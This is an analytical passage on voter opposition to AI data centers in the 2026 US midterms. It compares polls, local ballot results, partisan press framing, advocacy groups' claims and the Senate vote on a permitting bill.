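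Kovacevich is right that the winning candidates for governor had no common mandate for a ban, but nearly all of them supported tougher rules. ABC News reports a count by Data Center Watch of 34 winners, of whom 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

His argument explains the local measures much less well. Limits won easily in heavily Republican towns, where large majorities of Trump's 2024 voters must have supported them. Some of those voters may have turned against Trump since then, but in the national exit poll, most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted for Republican candidates.

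A Fox News survey found that 65% of Ohio voters opposed data centers built for AI, according to Pluribus News. If the people who voted in November opposed them at the same rate, at least one in six opposed data centers and did not vote for Brown.

Votes earlier in the year fit the same pattern. In Festus, Missouri, a solidly conservative city, voters voted out four Republican councilmen who had approved rezoning for a $6 billion data center, according to The Blaze's *Republicans must reject Big Tech land grabs or start losing elections*. Two of them lost by more than two to one. Dislike of Trump probably wasn't the main cause there, given the city's politics. The early date alone is weaker evidence of this, since Trump was already promoting data centers by then.

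Dislike of Trump probably contributed to the sharp rise in opposition to data centers among Democrats, as POLITICO's January survey suggested, but it can't easily explain why so many Republicans were opposed too. Kovacevich's account therefore fits the races for Congress and governor better than the 40 local wins for limits.

### Whether the agreement will last

Many voters have little time to study an issue and take their position from leaders they trust. If Republicans do this, Trump could gradually persuade them to support data centers. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax. But in polling that week, 47% of Republicans opposed data centers.

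Donors could also push the parties apart. In South Carolina, the Republican senator received $4.5 million from AI donors, and the Democrat Annie Andrews won the seat after running ads about "Data Center Darline". If donors mainly support Republicans, Democrats risk less by attacking the industry and Republicans have more reason to defend it.

Democrats may also want to keep an issue that seems to help them. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by four survey researchers, argues that the party has an electoral incentive to regulate AI in the new Congress. Their August survey found that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. A campaign that presents opposition as a Democratic cause could drive some of those Republicans away.

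So far, Trump's support for data centers has had little visible effect on Republican voters. About the same share of Republicans opposed local data centers in the November exit poll as in Gallup's March survey. The two polls used different methods, so a small decline in opposition could have gone undetected, but a large one would have shown up. Trump also weakened his own message over the summer by saying that Republican candidates who oppose data centers need not follow his lead, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*.

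Donors have not split strictly by party either. In Michigan, technology companies and utilities helped Stevens, a Democrat, while groups tied to a utility tried to defeat Carra, a Republican. Companies that need permits from whichever party is in power have good reason to support friendly candidates in both.

Challengers in either party can also use data centers against the person in office, as Hinojosa did against Abbott and Garrity did against Shapiro. Charles Franklin, the Marquette pollster, told Pluribus News that data centers "don't have a partisan friend". In January, Democrats will take over at least five more governorships and gain full control of five more state governments, so they will have to make more of the decisions about data centers. A Democratic governor who approves an unpopular project will give Republicans nearby a new reason to oppose it.

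National politicians may well divide further by party while neighbors of proposed data centers continue to oppose them regardless of party. In Wisconsin, Republicans became more opposed over ten months even as the gap between the parties grew. Residents can also form an opinion about a nearby data center without guidance from party leaders. The agreement between the parties would be at greater risk if Republican towns began voting for data centers before construction had started.

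### What officials have done since

Politicians may respond to what they think the election meant even if they are wrong about what caused it. In August, Brookings predicted that losses by several prominent supporters of data centers could encourage others to embrace restrictions.

The select board in Hollis, Maine, widened its proposed data center moratorium, and a committee in Indianapolis recommended against tax breaks for a data center, but the trustees of Sprigg Township, Ohio, declined to impose a moratorium.

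The new governors and members of Congress do not take office until January. On November 5, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Associated Press that he expected the winners to try to keep their promises. He warned that moratoriums could cost towns tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

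In Wisconsin, where Democrats will control the legislature and the governorship, Crowley told the Associated Press two days after the election that he was discussing what to propose. His ideas included making developers disclose more about their water and energy use, requiring community support before a project could go ahead, and protecting other customers and taxpayers from its energy costs. The examples in the AP's report did not include the moratorium he had endorsed during the campaign.

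## Press and campaign statements: how left and right read the result

Outlets on the left and the right agreed that data centers had lost the election, but disagreed on who else had lost. In *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, written for Fox's local stations, Miller (2026) looked "beyond political parties and individual candidates" and named data centers as the clear loser. Most other writers named a second loser: Republicans, Trump, technology billionaires or, in one case, the United States in its competition with China.

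### Who celebrated and who only reported

The progressive news site Common Dreams previewed votes in at least 44 municipalities in *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026), published on November 3, before the count. A day later, it celebrated the result in *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* (2026). In that article's summary, the site called the result "a resounding message" to Big Tech and asked whether lawmakers would "finally rein in the AI boom".

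Two other left-leaning sites welcomed the result. In The Intercept, *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) said that voters had fought back against "tech oligarchs". In Truthout, *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) paired the defeat of data centers with that of the Republicans. In Capital B, a nonprofit newsroom that covers Black communities, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connected the votes to decades of Black activism against industrial pollution.

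The response on the right was more mixed. Fox Business ran *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) as news, not opinion. Its dramatic headline alone isn't a sign of celebration, since the mainstream outlet Axios also used one for its report, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026). *Voters Revolt Against AI Data Centers, Rebuking Trump's Technocratic Agenda* (Kyrylenko, 2026), in The New American, a magazine tied to the far-right John Birch Society, plainly sided with the voters. *Voters Pull the Plug on Big Tech's AI Data Center Boom* (Eastman, 2026), on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, took a worried tone and suggested just below the headline that China "may have been the biggest winner".

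The table compares headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs, where an outlet's reading of an event is usually clearest. A dash means nothing stands out. Breitbart, a widely read populist site on the right, is missing because its report on the results could not be found.

| Writer and outlet | What it welcomed | Grievances named | Whom it blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betz, Fox Business | Nothing; it reported the result | Electricity costs, local control, land use, the speed of AI expansion | – |
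| Kyrylenko, The New American | A revolt by "ordinary Americans" | Washington ignoring what people want | Trump and technocrats |
| Eastman, Legal Insurrection | Nothing; it warned of a gain for China | – | – |
| Common Dreams | Big Tech's defeat and wins by candidates who opposed data centers | Energy use | Big Tech |
| Mansoor, The Intercept | A defeat for data centers "at all levels of government" | Bills, water, heat, health, the environment, the power of tech companies | "Tech oligarchs" |
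| Arria, Truthout | New limits on data centers, alongside Republican losses | Water, noise, health, the environment | – |
| Mahoney, Capital B | A chance for communities to decide what gets built | Bills, air pollution, water, environmental racism | Silicon Valley, including Elon Musk's xAI |

All four articles from the left and the Black press welcomed the result, compared with one of the three from the right. The sample is small, but it suggests that conservative outlets were less united in their enthusiasm than conservative voters in towns such as Wilmington, Ohio.

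### What the two sides have in common

Electricity bills are the most clearly shared complaint. Fox Business, The Intercept and Capital B all mention them. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that when he knocked on doors, people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". His account is more direct evidence of what voters say than an editor's summary, but much weaker evidence than a survey, because it relies on one organizer's memory of conversations in one region.

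The outlets also share an interest in who decides whether data centers get built. Betz lists local control among voters' concerns. Mahoney writes that Black environmental activists have long wanted "a meaningful say" in whether polluting facilities get built in their communities. Kyrylenko contrasts Washington's technological ambitions with "the will of ordinary Americans". A Fox Business reader, a Memphis activist and a member of the John Birch Society could all support a town's right to vote on a data center, even if they disagreed about almost every other local issue.

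Distrust of large technology companies also appears on both the left and the right. "Big Tech" is in headlines from Common Dreams, Legal Insurrection and Talking Points Memo, which ran *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers*. The complaint on the left is mostly about wealth and political power, while on the right it can also be religious or cultural. Around the time of the election, The New American was selling a print issue on the Burning Man festival with the cover line "Big Tech, Paganism & Your Future".

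Concern about water unites left and right less in the press than in the towns. The Intercept, Truthout and Capital B mention it, but it does not appear in the headlines, summaries or openings of the three articles from the right. Yet conservative farmers and ranchers in New Mexico were among those most worried about it. National editors may see water as an environmental issue, while ranchers see it as a property right.

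The openings of the seven articles hardly mention tax breaks, although objections to them could appeal to both left and right. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that officials who claim to have no money for schools "are also giving billions to data centers", and a conservative who dislikes subsidies could say much the same.

### A rebuke to whom?

Kyrylenko and several writers on the left agree that voters rebuked Trump, but they object to different things. The New American objects that Trump's support for data centers puts the plans of a technological elite above the wishes of citizens. Writers on the left more often object that his policies enrich billionaires and harm the environment.

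Criticism of Trump in The New American is also weak evidence about Republicans in general, because it is the magazine of the John Birch Society, which has attacked Republican presidents since Dwight Eisenhower. The criticism does show that some opponents of data centers are well to the right of Trump.

Legal Insurrection's concern about China is closer to that of Republican leaders such as House Speaker Mike Johnson, who has warned against a national pause for the same reason. It is hard to support as a reading of the local votes, because a developer turned away by one town can often build in another, and some of the projects at issue were either already dead or too far along for the vote to stop them. The concern applies more to statewide halts like those in New York and Texas, and most of all to a national moratorium. Even then, the Rainey Center's survey suggested that many voters might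 accept the risk.

### Loose descriptions of the vote

Some of the outlets that welcomed the result also exaggerated it. Common Dreams reported that voters had passed 43 of 44 measures "to pause or ban construction". By Ballotpedia's count, only 20 of the limit side's 40 wins were bans or moratoriums. Arria wrote that voters had approved 40 of 41 measures restricting data centers, but in 13 of those 40 the limit side won because voters rejected the measure. Arria also wrote that the votes took place in 13 states instead of ten.

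Mahoney wrote that voters had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota. But nine of the measures were advisory and could not halt anything, and Perry, Ohio, still allows data centers. Mahoney also wrote that 77% of voters rejected data centers. That figure looks more like the median across measures than the share of all votes, which Lundry put at 73%.

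Eastman, who seemed the least pleased of the writers, described the result most carefully, writing that voters had "backed restrictions or rejected pro-development measures" and quoting CNBC's explanation that Harwood's measure would have added a review for industrial projects.

These mistakes make the votes sound more alike and more binding than they were. A reader of Common Dreams could easily conclude that 43 towns had stopped construction, when some had only held advisory votes or gained a say over future projects. The mistakes don't change the basic result, which was lopsided by any count.

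The number of places that have acted without a public vote may matter more than the November results. Arria cites a report that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the midterms. If the report is right, councils and county boards made most of the decisions, and the November ballot accounts for a small part of the resistance.

### Explanations older than the vote

In August, before the vote, Kyrylenko (2026) criticized Trump in The New American article *Data Centers Become a Midterm Liability as Trump Keeps Pushing Them* for treating public opposition as a "public relations" problem. Three days later, DiFelice (2026) wrote in *How the Data Center Resistance Is Shaping the Midterms*, for the campaign group Food & Water Action, that candidates who opposed data centers were winning primaries and that others ignored the issue "at their own peril".

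Both predictions held up reasonably well. But each organization had settled on its reading more than two months before the vote, so its November article is poor evidence of why people voted as they did. A result of 40 to 1 would have fitted either reading. Such articles are much better evidence of how editors and activists want politicians to understand the result, and of what they will demand next. Columbia Journalism Review's *Reporting the backlash* lists the media with activists and politicians among those who have "questioned AI's ever-expanding infrastructure".

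Explanations in the articles sometimes conflict with the surveys. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that many Americans now judge data centers from the experience of living near one. That may be true in some towns, but in POLITICO's January poll, people who lived within a mile of a data center were more willing to accept a new one than people who lived at least 20 miles away. This suggests that experience is not the main source of opposition nationally. The poll doesn't rule out Parthasarathy's explanation, because it came before much of the year's campaigning and people near data centers may differ in other ways.

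Arria introduces Gallup's survey by listing worries about the environment, water, noise and health. The list leaves out bills and living costs, which opponents mentioned to Gallup slightly more often than water. This makes opposition look more like an environmental cause, and therefore more like a left-wing one.

### Food & Water Action's victory

Food & Water Action, the political arm of the environmental group Food & Water Watch, endorses candidates. It published *Elections Across U.S. Are Clear Rebuke of Unchecked AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) the morning after the election, while some races were still undecided. The subheading reads "Voters Decisively Reject Trump's Big Tech, Big Oil, Pro-Polluter Agenda".

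The statement supports this claim by listing seven states where candidates who supported moratoriums had won and nine congressional candidates who had won or were likely to. It also singles out two new senators, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan. All the winners it names are Democrats. The list does not include Chuck Gray, who won the Republican nomination for Wyoming's House seat while calling for a federal ban, even though a ban would go further than the moratorium the group wants.

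An organization that endorses candidates has a reason to emphasize their victories. But in a Democratic wave, those races are weaker evidence of opposition to data centers than the local measures are. The local measures don't fit the description of a vote against Trump's whole agenda, since many of his own voters supported limits.

The group's approach could also help turn opposition to data centers into a partisan cause. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch said this had happened with opposition to fracking. Republicans in Wilmington who voted to stop a data center may not want to hear that their vote was a rejection of the president.

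Food & Water Watch also wants Congress to impose a national moratorium on data center construction, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Food & Water Watch says midterm results rebuke rapid AI data center buildout* (2026). National action is reasonable because one town's ban does little to hold down prices on a regional grid. But people who voted for local control do not necessarily want Congress to decide.

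### What Gina Hinojosa promised Texas

Earthjustice Action, the political affiliate of the environmental law organization Earthjustice, published *Voters Have Spoken* by its president, Dillen (2026). Dillen's account agrees with Food & Water Action's on nearly everything except Texas. Food & Water Action includes Texas among the states where supporters of moratoriums won. Dillen names the other six but writes that Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas, campaigned on "tougher standards for data center development".

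Both could be right, because according to Ruddock, Hinojosa wanted Governor Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium that would last only until the legislature could pass restrictions. Once Abbott had paused construction, the candidates differed mainly over what should follow the pause, and Dillen's wording describes that better. Mansoor goes further than either group and writes that Hinojosa had promised a moratorium, which is not quite the same as asking an opponent for one.

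Mansoor also writes that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas all took tougher positions than their "incumbent Republican opponents". But Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate in Ohio, was not the incumbent. He too had called for a halt to construction, and omitting this makes the parties look further apart than they were.

Dillen's six states appear in the same order in Food & Water Action's statement, and so do the eight House candidates in Dillen's article. Food & Water Action's list of candidates adds only Matt Dunlap of Maine. One group probably copied the other's list, or both worked from the same one, so the second list adds little support to the first.

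### The industry's answer

Technology trade groups were also divided. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress saw the result as an anti-Trump wave and disputed that voters had given politicians a mandate to restrict data centers. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition expected the winners to keep their promises, and was closer to accepting that restrictions were coming and trying to limit them.

Kovacevich and Food & Water Action both treat Trump as central to the election, and their readings lead to the policies they each already favored. Food & Water Action sees the result as a rejection of an agenda shared by Trump and the technology companies, while Kovacevich thinks voters can reject Trump without objecting to the companies.

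### A mandate for and against the same bill

Dillen used the result to lobby the Senate, which was about to vote on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The bill would speed up federal approval of power lines, pipelines and other large projects. Dillen argued it would mainly help companies bring gas to data centers. It would exempt pipeline expansions from environmental review, limit the power of states and tribes to interfere, and prevent courts from blocking projects with injunctions. Power lines for clean energy would take years longer. A vote for the bill, Dillen wrote, "would ignore the message" voters were sending.

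Dillen gives the fullest list of grievances in any of these texts: secrecy, bills, air pollution, water, noise, the loss of a sense of place and the power of the richest companies. But Dillen's claim that no issue "activated more Americans" in the election is hard to reconcile with polls in which few voters named data centers as their most important issue.

The title of Dillen's article, which continues "No Dirty Data Centers", describes the vote too narrowly. The 25 MW limit in Trenton, Ohio, for example, applies whether a data center runs on gas or solar power. Climate Power's polling found that clean power makes data centers more popular, but mainly among Democratic groups, so many of the Republicans who voted for limits may not have cared how the power was generated.

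Supporters of BAAJA could also claim to be answering voters. Greenwood (2026), in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, reports that one provision would make AI companies and developers pay for the power and grid improvements their data centers need. Newsweek's headline presents a vote against BAAJA as sparing data centers those costs, while Dillen presents a vote for it as a gift to the same companies. Residents who voted for the same local ban could disagree about which reading is right. One worried about energy bills might prefer Newsweek's, and one worried about a gas pipeline might prefer Dillen's.

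On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to move the bill forward. At least 21 of the 25 opponents were Democrats. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 20 of the votes in favor came from Democrats and the independents who caucus with them. The party's senators therefore split nearly in half. In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) called the bill a major boost to the AI boom and reported that Congress had approved it by December 1.
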